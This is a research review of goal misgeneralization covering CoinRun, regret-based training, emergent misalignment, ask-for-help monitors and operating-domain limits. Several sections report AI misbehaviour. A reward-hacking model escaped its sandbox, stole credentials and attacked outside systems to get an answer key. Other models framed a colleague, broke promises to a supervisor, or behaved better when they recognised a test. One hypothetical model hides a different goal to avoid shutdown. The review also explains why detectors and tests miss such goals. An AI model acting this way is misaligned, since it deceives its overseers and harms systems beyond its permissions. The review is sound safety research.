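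The researchers also examined the CoinRun agent's two parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that predicts future reward, which guides the actor's training. The critic predicted the most reward near the end wall, and the presence of the coin made no clear difference. The researchers then made the wall passable. If the actor shared the critic's goal, it should have stopped at the wall, but it went straight through in all 114 cases. The actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value the wall, so they had learned different goals, and neither was the intended one.

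*CoinRun* (2023) reports an agent that did learn to pursue the coin. The agent kept learning on the test levels without rewards. This approach is useful if a developer can collect unlabelled examples of the new conditions, but those examples have to include situations where the two goals call for different actions.

### Defining a goal from behaviour

To say that an agent "pursues" the end of the level, researchers need a way to tell pursuit from mere movement. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$, the record of what the system did. In the first, the system is an agent trying to maximise some reward $R$. In the second, it is a "device" $d$ that follows a fixed rule without aiming at anything. Each explanation averages over many possibilities:

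$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d).$$

The weights $\eta$ give the prior plausibility of each reward or device. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the system earns little reward in the new environment and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average. We can then use Bayes' rule to find which rewards best explain the behaviour.

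The researchers tested this definition on a grid of 20 by 20 squares. One path went directly to where the goal used to be. Its negative log probability was 14.1 under the agent explanation and 30 under the device explanation, so the path was about eight million times more probable under the agent explanation. Another path wandered at random until it met a memorised route. Its negative log probability was 72 under the agent explanation and 69 under the device explanation, and the method gave a 6.7% probability that the path came from an agent.

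This approach requires somebody to list the possible goals and devices. In the grid, every goal was to reach a particular square, so the list already included the wrong goal. The devices could detect only the type of square ahead, and a different class of devices would have given different probabilities. The researchers scripted the paths to imitate each type of failure, so the test supports the definition but does not apply it to a trained network. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in complex environments and does not naturally fit systems of several agents.

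Shah and colleagues avoid these lists by defining capability through tuning. A model is capable of a task if it would do the task well given a better prompt or a little extra training, where "little" is relative to learning the task from scratch. Its goals are the tasks it already does well without such help. An agent that ran past the coin because it could not recognise coins in unusual places might lack the capability in this sense. Its behaviour would then be a capability failure under their definition but goal misgeneralization under the other. Shah and colleagues call their account of capability provisional and do not specify how much tuning is too much.

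### Examples beyond reward training

This broader definition let Shah and colleagues include systems that had not learned from rewards. In one experiment, they gave Gopher, a DeepMind language model from 2021, ten worked examples of a simple dialogue. Each began with an arithmetic expression with two unknowns, and the computer asked the user for both values before giving the answer. Gopher then correctly handled expressions with one or three unknowns. When there were none, it asked redundant questions such as "What's 6?" before answering. All ten examples were consistent with always asking a question before answering, although the prompt's written instructions implied otherwise.

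Shah and colleagues left open whether a second example is goal misgeneralization. InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. It may have learned to be informative from innocent requests and then answered harmful ones the same way. But OpenAI had told the people who rated its answers to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred harmful answers in training too. In that case the feedback was wrong and the example isn't goal misgeneralization.

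Researchers have also interpreted some well-known image classification errors as goal misgeneralization, including a skin-cancer classifier that was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler. The term adds less here, because relying on rulers is a shortcut and a classifier takes no further actions in which it could pursue a goal.

In another experiment, an agent's own progress caused the shift. It earned rewards for chopping trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. While the agent was unskilled, getting better at chopping served both the goal of chopping as fast as possible and the goal of chopping sustainably. Once it became skilled, it usually cleared the whole forest and then earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned to chop sustainably. A developer could not have prevented this by keeping the environment fixed, because the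 shift required no outside change.

Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralization, so the examples show that it can happen but give little information about how often it does.

### Why average reward can miss a wrong goal

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study how common the separating situations must be. They call a level "distinguishing" if a policy that is ideal for the proxy goal can fall well short on the true one. Let $\alpha$ be the share of such levels in training, $\beta$ their share in deployment, and $C$ the size of the shortfall in each such level.

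Standard training optimises for average reward. For example, a mouse might earn a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, which is in the top left corner in 99.9% of its training mazes. A mouse that always goes to that corner averages at least 0.999, while one that always reaches the cheese averages 1. Training never reaches the exact optimum, and if it stops within 0.01 of it, it can stop at the corner-seeking mouse. If the cheese is never in the corner after deployment, that mouse may earn nothing.

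The first theorem generalizes this. Suppose rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and training accepts any policy whose average reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, at least one acceptable policy pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment and falls short of the best possible reward by more than $\beta C$. Whether training finds this policy depends on inductive bias.

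The alternative is to train against regret, which is the gap between the best possible reward in a level $\theta$ and the reward that policy $\pi$ actually earns:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

An adversary chooses the levels where regret is highest, and training tries to minimise that regret. The adversary would challenge the corner-seeking mouse with mazes that have the cheese elsewhere, however rare those mazes were originally. An adversary that minimised reward instead might choose unsolvable mazes, which would teach the mouse nothing. Regret in those mazes is zero, so a regret-based adversary gains nothing by choosing them.

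The second theorem is that this objective prevents the failure. The policy observes which level it is in, so an ideal policy would have zero regret on every level. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that ideal has a worst-case regret of at most $\varepsilon$, so its regret is at most $\varepsilon$ on every mixture of levels, including the one in deployment. The guarantee covers only levels that the adversary can choose.

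The researchers compared the two objectives in three small grid games, with values of $\alpha$ from 0.001% to 10%. The standard method needed about 10% distinguishing levels to learn the right goal in two games, and about 1% in the third. In the game with cheese in the corner, every regret-based method succeeded at 1%. The most advanced, ACCEL, keeps a collection of high-regret levels and makes edited copies of them. With exact regret values, it was robust in all three games even at 0.001%.

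Calculating exact regret requires knowing the best possible result, which an algorithm can work out for a small maze but rarely for a real task. The practical version instead uses the best result the agent has achieved in that level. Suppose an agent could open three chests but has never opened more than one. If it still opens one, its estimated regret is zero, but its true regret is two chests. The adversary then skips a level the agent needs to train on. In the keys-and-chests game, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than the standard method.

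The regret-based methods also struggled when distinguishing levels were very rare, because the adversary had few to use. If there were none, ACCEL could succeed only by creating them through its edits. The theory also assumes that the reward is correct in these rare situations, where designers have had the least practice at specifying it. Someone would still have to add deep water to a driving simulator before an adversary could use it.

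### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on a narrow set of examples, 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that fine-tuning on secure code did not produce this effect. The same insecure code mostly did not produce it either when the training data presented the code as material for a security course. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats this control as defining the phenomenon. Since the code was the same, the model must have been responding to what the context implied about the code's purpose.

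*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect with incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money with suggestions such as robbing a bank. The researchers also produced the effect in a reasoning model using only a grader that rewarded incorrect answers. Because a reward carries much less information than a written example, they suspect that the model already contained a representation of a malicious character and that training activated it.

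They looked for that representation with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features. Out of 2.1 million features, they identified ten that strongly controlled misalignment, including one for a "toxic persona". Strengthening that feature in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned models reduced such answers. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports a similar experiment, in which blocking a small set of internal directions during fine-tuning cut misalignment from 27.7% to 0%. Adding those directions to an untouched model raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%.

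This resembles goal misgeneralization in that "write insecure code when asked for code" and "be malicious" both fit the training data but lead to different answers on new questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for training runs in which the model learned the narrow task equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere. They found no strong examples, which suggests that training is biased towards the broad solution, though other changes to training might still produce a narrow one.

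The result still doesn't fit the definition of goal misgeneralization well, because the definition requires correct feedback and researchers deliberately trained these models to give bad answers. The models also misbehave in only a fraction of their answers, whereas Shah and colleagues wanted examples of a system performing some other task nearly perfectly. The type of misbehaviour varies with the training data too. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice give harmful recommendations.

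It is also unclear how much of the measured effect is misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that scores change substantially when different judges grade identical answers, and that the scores do not distinguish misalignment from a general loss of capability. The second finding is a serious problem for classifying the effect as goal misgeneralization, which requires that the system keep its capabilities.

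Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples fully reversed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reports almost immediate recovery at first, but attributes most of it to differences in the length of the training answers. Once the lengths matched, its models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) criticises explanations based on internal features for relying on complicated and subjectively defined interventions.

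### Models that learn to please the grader

Developers sometimes reward cheating by accident, though they do not normally train models on deliberately bad advice. In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to exploit flaws in their coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the study with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). In one setting they told the models about three loopholes and prohibited their use. The models learned to use the loopholes anyway because doing so earned rewards.

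The spread to other behaviour was much less consistent. In four runs of the Olmo models that had learned about the loopholes from invented documents, overall misalignment ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%. Most of the increase came from one test, in which the models framed a colleague in 15% to 65% of cases. GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model from OpenAI, showed little increase after it learned to cheat. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently found that cheating increased misalignment and that inoculation prompting reduced it. This technique tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable in that context, so cheating no longer implies a general willingness to break rules.

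In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) tried this at a larger scale, training a large Claude model on 80 of Anthropic's real training environments that they knew to be exploitable. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its isolated environment, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to obtain an answer key. An earlier version, before it learned to cheat, never made unauthorised attacks. But when a test had no clear grader and offered no reward for misbehaviour, the trained model appeared aligned.

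These cases start with a badly specified reward, because the training environments rewarded cheating. The later behavior looks more like goal misgeneralization, because exploiting a flawed coding test and attacking another company's computers are very different actions that both serve the goal of getting a high score by any means. The model's written reasoning also put heavy emphasis on satisfying the grader. The two faults therefore occurred in sequence, and correcting the reward in those 80 environments would have addressed the first.

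Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, come closest to a CoinRun experiment for language models. As long as the grader is accurate, "do what the developer wants" and "do what the grader rewards" lead to the same behaviour. To separate them, the researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, graders rewarded a certain coding style $f$ and the developer wanted the opposite. In the other's, the preferences were reversed. They then measured

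$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants } f) - \text{rate}_f(\text{developer wants } f).$$

If the first copy uses the style 80% of the time and the second 20%, the gap is 60 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignores both preferences has a gap of zero, and one that follows the developer's preference has a negative gap.

The researchers applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. The gap grew during training, while the models' preferences between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed much less. The later version's honesty also depended more on whether it believed that graders rewarded honesty. In one test, it had to promise a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool that it needed for the task, and its belief about the grader strongly affected whether it broke the promise.

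This evidence fits the mechanism well, because the researchers changed what the model believed and saw which of two candidate goals its behaviour followed. Whether the behaviour meets the full definition of goal misgeneralization depends on the original training rewards. If training sometimes rewarded cheating, that flaw may have taught the model to prefer the grader, and the published results do not separate this cause from goal misgeneralization.

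### Whether "goal" is the right word

The CoinRun agent already gives a reason to be careful with the word "goal", since its actor and critic had learned different ones. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, make a broader objection. They argue that language models are not naturally optimisers and that many of their failures serve no consistent aim. To measure this, they gave models the same task at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

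$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}.$$

Hägele and colleagues measured the incoherence of models' errors on a scale from 0, for a model that picks the same wrong answer every time, to 1, for a model whose mistakes are entirely inconsistent. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, coding and safety tests. Errors became more incoherent the longer a model reasoned or acted. Larger models were more coherent on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones. The researchers therefore expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

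Incoherence is a share of the error, so it can rise while a model makes fewer mistakes of both kinds. The coding measure also compares which software tests a model's answers pass. A model that always tried to finish as quickly as possible might fail different tests each time and so appear incoherent. The newer models that attack outside systems to obtain an answer key take many steps towards one result, which is hard to describe as random error.

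*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) questions the division between goals and capabilities. It studies agents that propose targets for themselves and estimate whether they can reach them. Rejecting an impossible target takes skill, but it also changes what the agent pursues, so getting better at it reduces failures of both capability and goal. The paper accepts the division as a sensible description of behaviour, although the two are not so clearly separated inside its own agents.

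Shah and colleagues need only the behavioural description. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which we attribute a goal to something when that helps predict what it will do. If we assume that the CoinRun agent's goal is to reach the right-hand end, we can predict how it will move through a new level, including that it will pass through an opening in the wall. If no goal predicts a model's mistakes better than chance, the stance gives no reason to attribute one, and Hägele and colleagues' description is better.

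This reply is convincing as long as researchers choose the candidate goals before the test. If they choose afterwards, they can find a goal that fits almost any behaviour. In the flight example, the weights (0.999, −5, 2) fit the assistant's choices just as well as (1, −5, 2). The experiments with the passable wall and the conflicting documents about graders are good because each created a situation where two named goals predicted different actions.

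The behavioural approach is harder to apply to a case that Shah and colleagues themselves describe, in which two models act identically throughout training. One does its task as intended, while the other has a different goal but behaves well because it predicts that its developers may shut it down if it misbehaves. A developer who has only the training record cannot tell which model will behave well later, and the second model may also recognise a test designed to tell them apart.

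## Whether detection or a bounded domain catches a wrong goal

Two goals can fit the same training record, so a developer may need run-time checks to notice that a system has learned the wrong one. The agent that ran past the coin is a good test case for those checks because the failure is simple and the intended goal is clear.

### The coin case under each approach

An OOD detector flags unfamiliar inputs. The coin, walls, monsters and backgrounds in the test levels all appeared in training, and only the coin's position is new. If the coin covers 20 of the 4,096 pixels in a small image, moving it changes at most 40 pixels, or about 1% of the image, whereas a different background can change most of the image. A detector that scores overall appearance may therefore rate many harmless levels as stranger than one where the coin has moved. A detector that uses the agent's own features may also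 miss the change, because the agent never needed the coin's position during training and its features may not record it.

An ODD monitor detects the moved coin only if someone listed coin position as a condition. A designer would probably think to list the width of gaps and the number of monsters, because these make the game harder. They might leave out coin position, because putting the coin in the middle of the level makes the game easier, if anything.

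An alarm for declines in basic skills, such as clearing gaps, would not go off, because the agent runs and jumps as well as before. A count of collected coins would reveal the problem, though only after the agent had missed some.

### When a bounded domain is enough

A bounded domain can still prevent harm from a wrong goal if two conditions hold. This is reasoning from the definitions, not a published theorem. Let $\tilde A(s)$ be the actions that the proxy goal recommends in situation $s$, $A^*(s)$ the actions that the intended goal recommends, and $D$ the set of situations inside the domain. The goals must agree throughout the domain:

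$$\tilde A(s) \subseteq A^*(s) \quad \text{for every } s \in D.$$

The ODD monitor must also measure the variable that separates situations where the goals agree from those where they do not. As in any ODD argument, the fallback must be safe too.

A proxy goal does no harm if every action it allows is also acceptable under the intended goal, even if the intended goal allows other actions too. For example, the intended goal might allow two routes to the coin and the proxy goal only one of them. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' version of this condition, which applies to whole policies, training on a level cannot discourage the proxy goal if every policy that is ideal for the proxy is also ideal for the true goal.

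In CoinRun, the separating variable is the coin's distance from the right end of the level. Suppose the ODD requires the coin to be in the last 2% of the level, and the monitor reads the coin's position from the game's data. The agent then collects the coin in nearly every level it plays, even if nobody knows that the agent is heading for the wall rather than the coin.

If the designer sets the limit at 20% instead, the goals do not agree throughout the domain. The agent may run underneath a coin on a ledge 15% from the end while the monitor correctly reports that conditions are inside the ODD. If a tenth of levels have coins between 2% and 20% from the end, and the agent misses half of those coins, it fails in 5% of levels without an alarm.

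Even if the 2% limit is right, the measurement can also fail. A monitor that checks only the monsters and the gaps will allow the agent to play a level with the coin in the middle.

A designer has to suspect that coin position matters before writing a limit on it. That designer can often move the coin during training instead, and Langosco and colleagues needed to do so in only 2% of levels. The limit is therefore most useful when retraining is impractical, or when nobody knows what the system should do outside the domain. Inspecting the policy directly can also help. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* presents a 2026 case study in which the goal was always in the top right corner of a grid, and argues that writing the policy as a readable decision tree makes this kind of mistake easier to detect.

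Another option is to keep the domain so close to the training conditions that any goal consistent with training leads to acceptable actions. A factory robot might work only at one bench, with the same parts and lighting as in training. The designer then doesn't have to identify the proxy goal, but the monitor has to check everything that stayed constant in training, including things nobody noticed. An OOD detector is built for nearly the same task, so the changes it misses matter here too.

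### Agents that ask for help

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested detection on this case in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained a novice on levels with the coin at the right-hand end and an expert on levels with the coin in random places. The novice then played 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins. At each step, a rule determined whether to use the novice's action or "ask for help" by using the expert's.

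Five of the rules measured the novice's uncertainty about its next action. Under one of them, the novice asked for help when the probability of its top action fell below a threshold. The researchers set the thresholds using training levels. At the 20th percentile, the novice asked whenever that probability was lower than in 80% of training steps.

All five rules did better than no help, and about equally well. But the novice asked for help mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it met the coin in the middle of the level. This is probably because running right had always been correct, so the novice's action probabilities looked normal beside the coin and became unusual only at the wall, where the level had always ended before.

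The researchers then tried Deep SVDD, a detector that learns to map training inputs close to a central point and flags inputs that it maps far from that point. It did better on the novice's features than on the raw image. However, a rule that asked for help at random, with the same probability at every step, clearly beat the five uncertainty rules and roughly matched Deep SVDD. Random requests are spread across the level, so some come before the novice has passed the coin.

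To see how much better a rule could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two more on the test levels, which a developer facing unknown conditions could not do. Both did far better than every other rule. The rule that received the image asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The rule that received only the novice's features asked 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges, where many of the coins were.

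Trinh and colleagues take this as a sign that the novice's features do not represent the coin at all. The evidence is indirect, because a rule may ignore information in its input if ledges are an easier clue. But the image contained a usable warning, and none of the methods based on the novice's internal state detected it.

A follow-up by Czempin and colleagues gave the expert control for the rest of the level after a single request. As Plaut reports in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, the more sophisticated detectors again failed to beat random requests, this time made at the start of a level. Two simple rules did best. One used the probability of the novice's top action. The other ignored the input and asked with a fixed probability $q$ at each step, so that after $t$ steps it had asked with probability

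$$1-(1-q)^t.$$

With $q = 1\%$, this probability is about 40% after 50 steps and 87% after 200. The rule works like a loose time limit on levels that the novice has not finished. Plaut points out that it succeeds only because going to the wall first does no harm in CoinRun. If pursuing the wrong goal caused harm within ten steps, the rule would ask in time in only about 10% of levels.

The weakness extends beyond wrong goals. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compares 23 methods for deciding when a novice should hand control to an expert, across 19 environments that include games and simulated robot tasks. Each request for help carried a penalty, and the novice never interacted with the expert during training. To choose thresholds without seeing the test conditions, the researchers had an undertrained copy of the novice request help from the fully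 trained one on training tasks.

No method was best in more than 3 of the 19 environments, and random requests again did surprisingly well. Simple confidence scores beat Deep SVDD in 10 environments. The benchmark's version of CoinRun makes the levels harder instead of moving the coin, so these results are better evidence about capability failures than about goal misgeneralization. When the researchers trained rules directly on the test tasks, including the raw observation usually helped, which agrees with Trinh and colleagues' result.

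When to ask should also depend on more than confidence. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out in its review of deferral that the best rule also depends on how well the expert would do, and that timely deferral is more valuable when an early error is irreversible. Experts can also be a poor guide. Berthelot, Preux and Akrour (2026), in *When (and How) to Trust the Expert*, studied agents that consult an existing controller while they learn. When the controller was already about as good as the agent could become alone, one method did worse than learning without an expert.

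### Detectors for systems that act

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards for its actions, has its own literature on OOD detection. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) separates sensory anomalies, which affect what the agent observes, from semantic anomalies, which change how the environment responds to its actions. *DEEDEE* (2025) gives altered wind or gravity as examples of semantic anomalies. Moving the coin changes where objects start, but it fits neither description because the image is still accurate and jumping works as before.

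Detectors in this field also need careful testing, because their scores can drift during a run even when nothing is wrong. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, tested eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander with nine types of anomaly. They compared each score with the score at the same moment in a matching run without the anomaly. This comparison lowered one detector's AUROC from a raw 90% to 54%, barely better than chance.

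The same researchers compared 15 detectors across six environments in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Their own detector had the highest AUROC, at 95.8%, and wrongly flagged 12.8% of normal steps when it caught 95% of anomalous ones. They recommend a simpler version that did about as well. It learns a model $q$ of how the environment changes and measures how surprising each change is:

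$$-\log q(s_{t+1}\mid s_t, a_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the current state, $a_t$ the action and $s_{t+1}$ the next state. The detector adjusts this for what is normal at that point in a run and averages it over the last 20 steps.

These are strong results for broken sensors, faulty actuators and altered physics. But the coin agent's movements are predictable, since choosing to run right moves it right as usual. Mittag and colleagues note that such models cannot detect that an agent is in unfamiliar territory if every step remains predictable. Adding a score for unusual combinations of state and action gave no clear benefit in their tests, but those tests injected faults rather than rearranging a level and keeping its physics the same.

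Developers of language model agents face a similar problem. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) studies "silent failures", in which an agent misses its goal without an error or crash. Its detector compares each run with successful ones and scores the run by its most unusual step. This helps only if the successful runs make the intended goal clear. If every successful run had the coin at the right-hand end, a run to the wall would look normal.

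### Comparing the goal with the instruction

A monitor could instead estimate a system's goal and compare it with the intended one. In *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, Srivastava and Aqlan (2026) tried this on OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot using camera images and written instructions. Their simulated scene allowed ten tasks. When they told the robot not to do one of them, it did the forbidden task in 95 of 120 runs (79%) and stalled in the rest. It completed 78% of tasks when told to do them, so the prohibition had no detectable effect.

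A monitor that measured uncertainty in the robot's actions flagged only 21% of the forbidden runs. Another, meant to flag runs in which it predicted the robot would succeed at the forbidden task, flagged 7%. The researchers also trained a probe to read the robot's goal from the model's internal activity. It flagged all 95 forbidden runs, but also all 25 in which the robot stalled. The probe was detecting the task named in the instruction, so it was no more useful than searching the instruction for the word "not".

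The probe did better when the researchers changed the instruction partway through a run. In 23 runs, the robot completed a task other than the one in the new instruction. The researchers left out six of these runs, which ended within 10 steps of the change. On the other 17, the probe's AUROC was 96%, compared with 67% for action uncertainty. A monitor that used only the camera image and the instruction scored 93%, so access to the model's internals may be unnecessary.

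The sample is small, and the monitors worked from a list of ten possible tasks. The ignored prohibitions may also not be goal misgeneralization, although the researchers describe them that way. The model's fine-tuning instructions contained no negations, so it may have been unable to follow them. Either way, the robot acted skilfully and monitors based on uncertainty mostly failed to flag it. Srivastava and Aqlan recommend enforcing prohibitions outside the instruction, as an ODD would.

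### The case for caution

Plaut, who co-wrote the ask-for-help studies, uses them in a broader research agenda. Plaut starts from the premise that if a system behaved well in training and badly in use, a difference between the two settings is a likely cause. Plaut allows for exceptions, such as faults too rare to notice in training and harm that arises only when several systems interact.

Plaut considers three other responses to distribution shift insufficient. Training cannot cover every situation, because the world keeps changing. A system also cannot always generalise correctly from its training data. For example, a coffee-making robot trained on an empty worktop cannot know whether breaking a vase is good, bad or neutral. Constant human supervision requires too many people, who may also react too slowly, and an AI supervisor could itself misgeneralise. Plaut therefore proposes that systems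 recognise unfamiliar situations, ask for help and act cautiously until it arrives.

Theory gives this proposal some support. An agent choosing between two unmarked doors, one leading to permanent reward and the other to permanent failure, cannot learn by trial and error, because the first mistake is final. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that in general an agent must either keep asking a mentor at a steady rate or face near-certain catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class that is learnable in the standard sense, the agent can ask less and less often and still do almost as well as the mentor. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2026) study agents that also transfer knowledge between similar states.

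That last assumption is the weak point in the coin case. If similarity depends on pixels, a level with the coin in the middle is very close to one with the coin at the end, and the agent will wrongly reuse what it knows. The agent would ask for help if similarity depended on coin position, because the levels would then be far apart. Plaut acknowledges that the algorithm must calculate similarity perfectly, which is unrealistic, and leaves open whether standard OOD detectors measure a suitable kind of similarity. The detectors in Trinh and colleagues' experiment apparently did not measure a suitable kind.

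Language models may be easier to make cautious. Bonagiri and colleagues tested 12 of them on 144 simulated tool-use tasks. According to Plaut, detailed instructions on when to quit raised the average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. The study did not test a prompt that urged safety without mentioning quitting, so the option to quit may not explain the gain.

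The main objection to the agenda is that a system confident in the wrong goal has no reason to ask. The rule "go right" gives the coin agent a clear answer at every step, so it has no uncertainty to report. A more capable system might know that its developers want something else and avoid asking because they would interfere.

Plaut accepts that a misaligned system would probably misreport its uncertainty, but replies that the approach is meant to shape training rather than to catch such a system later. If training makes a system uncertain about its objective, the system can learn the objective by asking. This is a reasonable answer if the training works, but the system has to be uncertain between the right alternatives. CoinRun training rewarded the agent equally for seeking the coin and for seeking the wall, so it gave the agent no incentive to treat them as separate possibilities.

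Handovers that don't depend on the system's uncertainty avoid this difficulty. A supervisor can take over at random, after a time limit, or when a separate monitor finds a mismatch with the instruction. Random requests worked well, which supports using such measures where mistakes do little harm. But if a single mistake would be very harmful, the supervisor would have to intervene almost constantly.

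### Changes that the system causes

Some conditions in an ODD taxonomy change because of what the system does, although designers can easily treat them as independent of it. The tree-chopping agent, for example, thinned its forest until chopping quickly and chopping sustainably required different actions.

A minimum number of trees would have been a good limit in that case, because both goals lead to the same behavior above it and a monitor can count trees. But a designer who assumed the forest would not change would have had no reason to include the limit.

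Many copies of a system acting at once can have similar effects, as when Waymo's cars in San Francisco created a backlog of confirmation requests. An ODD written for one car would not normally limit how many other cars are waiting for an answer.

Asking for help can cause a distribution shift too. Danesh and colleagues point out that an expert's presence is new to a novice that trained alone. If the expert moves the novice somewhere it would never have reached by itself and then returns control, the novice has to continue from an unfamiliar position.

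### Being tested and being deployed

Tests inside an ODD are useful because a system should behave the same way later under the same conditions. Rain at 3 mm/h affects a car's sensors on a test track much as it does on a public road. This assumption is weaker for a system that can recognise a test. Studies in 2025 and 2026 found that advanced language models can often tell evaluations from ordinary use, and that some behave better when they appear to recognise an evaluation.

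Plaut treats the change from supervised to unsupervised operation as a critical distribution shift. If a model has learned to behave well only when someone is checking, the proxy goal and the intended one lead to different behavior when no one is, just as they do in CoinRun when the coin is moved. But a developer cannot solve the problem by limiting the domain to tests, because the model is useful only outside them.

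The other checks do not help much either. If a model passes 1,000 independent tests, a developer can normally be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.3%. But if the model recognised the tests, this figure applies only to situations it identifies as tests. An OOD detector fitted to test inputs might detect that real inputs are different, but it would then flag ordinary use in general.

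A test result can mislead even when the model does not recognise that it is being tested. For example, the Claude model that had learned to seek high scores appeared aligned when misbehaviour brought no reward. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes the general point that there are limits to predicting an agent's decisions out of distribution from its past behaviour.

Developers can narrow the gap by building tests from real tasks, or by reviewing a random sample of real work that the model cannot tell apart from the rest. If the model misbehaves in one task in 1,000, and reviewers check 1% of tasks and recognise all the misbehaviour they see, they should expect to find one case per 100,000 tasks. A service that handles a million tasks a day would reach that number in under three hours, by which time the model would have misbehaved about 100 times.

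## Specifying an operating domain for a general-purpose model

An operating domain can limit the harm from a wrong goal or a missing skill only if someone can write the domain down. Engineers of driverless cars have a standard vocabulary for this, covering roads, weather and traffic. Developers of general-purpose models have no agreed equivalent, though researchers have proposed ways to build one.

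### One risk assessment for each use

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposed extending the ODD from driving to AI systems in general. Khlaaf argues that most audits examine general properties of a system without specifying where and how people will use it. But the harm from a mistake depends on the use; an invented date does more damage in a court filing than in a pub quiz. Without a stated operating envelope, an assessor has to consider every possible application and its risks, which Khlaaf calls "intractable" because there are so many.

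She compares this with type certification in aviation, where an authority approves a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements. There is no standard way to certify a "generic" vehicle for every domain. She therefore thinks that insisting on evaluating general models for all conceivable tasks first would go against established safety practice. The analogy is a good argument for narrower assessments, but it is limited because a chatbot user, unlike an airline passenger, can change what the system is being used for with a single sentence, for example from recipes to drug doses.

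Khlaaf's ODD taxonomy for AI has five categories:

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Application or domain | Human health, law, finance |
| Users and agents | End users, people whose data the system uses, data labellers, human reviewers |
| Vector (where a hazard enters or spreads) | Sensors, training data, source code, user interface |
| Protected characteristics | Age, disability, race |
| Assets | Data, computing power, staff, money |

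The categories become columns in a table of hazards. In one of Khlaaf's examples, the hazard is a dataset that represents some groups poorly, and the trigger is the use of a skin-cancer classifier on non-white skin. The assessor enters "human health", "end user", "training data", "race" and "data" in the five columns, and lists a higher risk of missed cancers as the effect. The assessor then rates the hazard by severity and frequency, proposes a remedy and rates the hazard again. Khlaaf leaves the method of estimating frequency to later research. This is a large gap, because half of the rating depends on frequency.

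Each intended use needs its own assessment. Khlaaf's sample lists contain 17 applications, 19 protected characteristics and 7 kinds of asset, which makes 2,261 combinations, or 133 for a single application. The assessor still needs a much narrower description of the application than "human health", which covers both a skin-cancer classifier and a hospital's appointment system.

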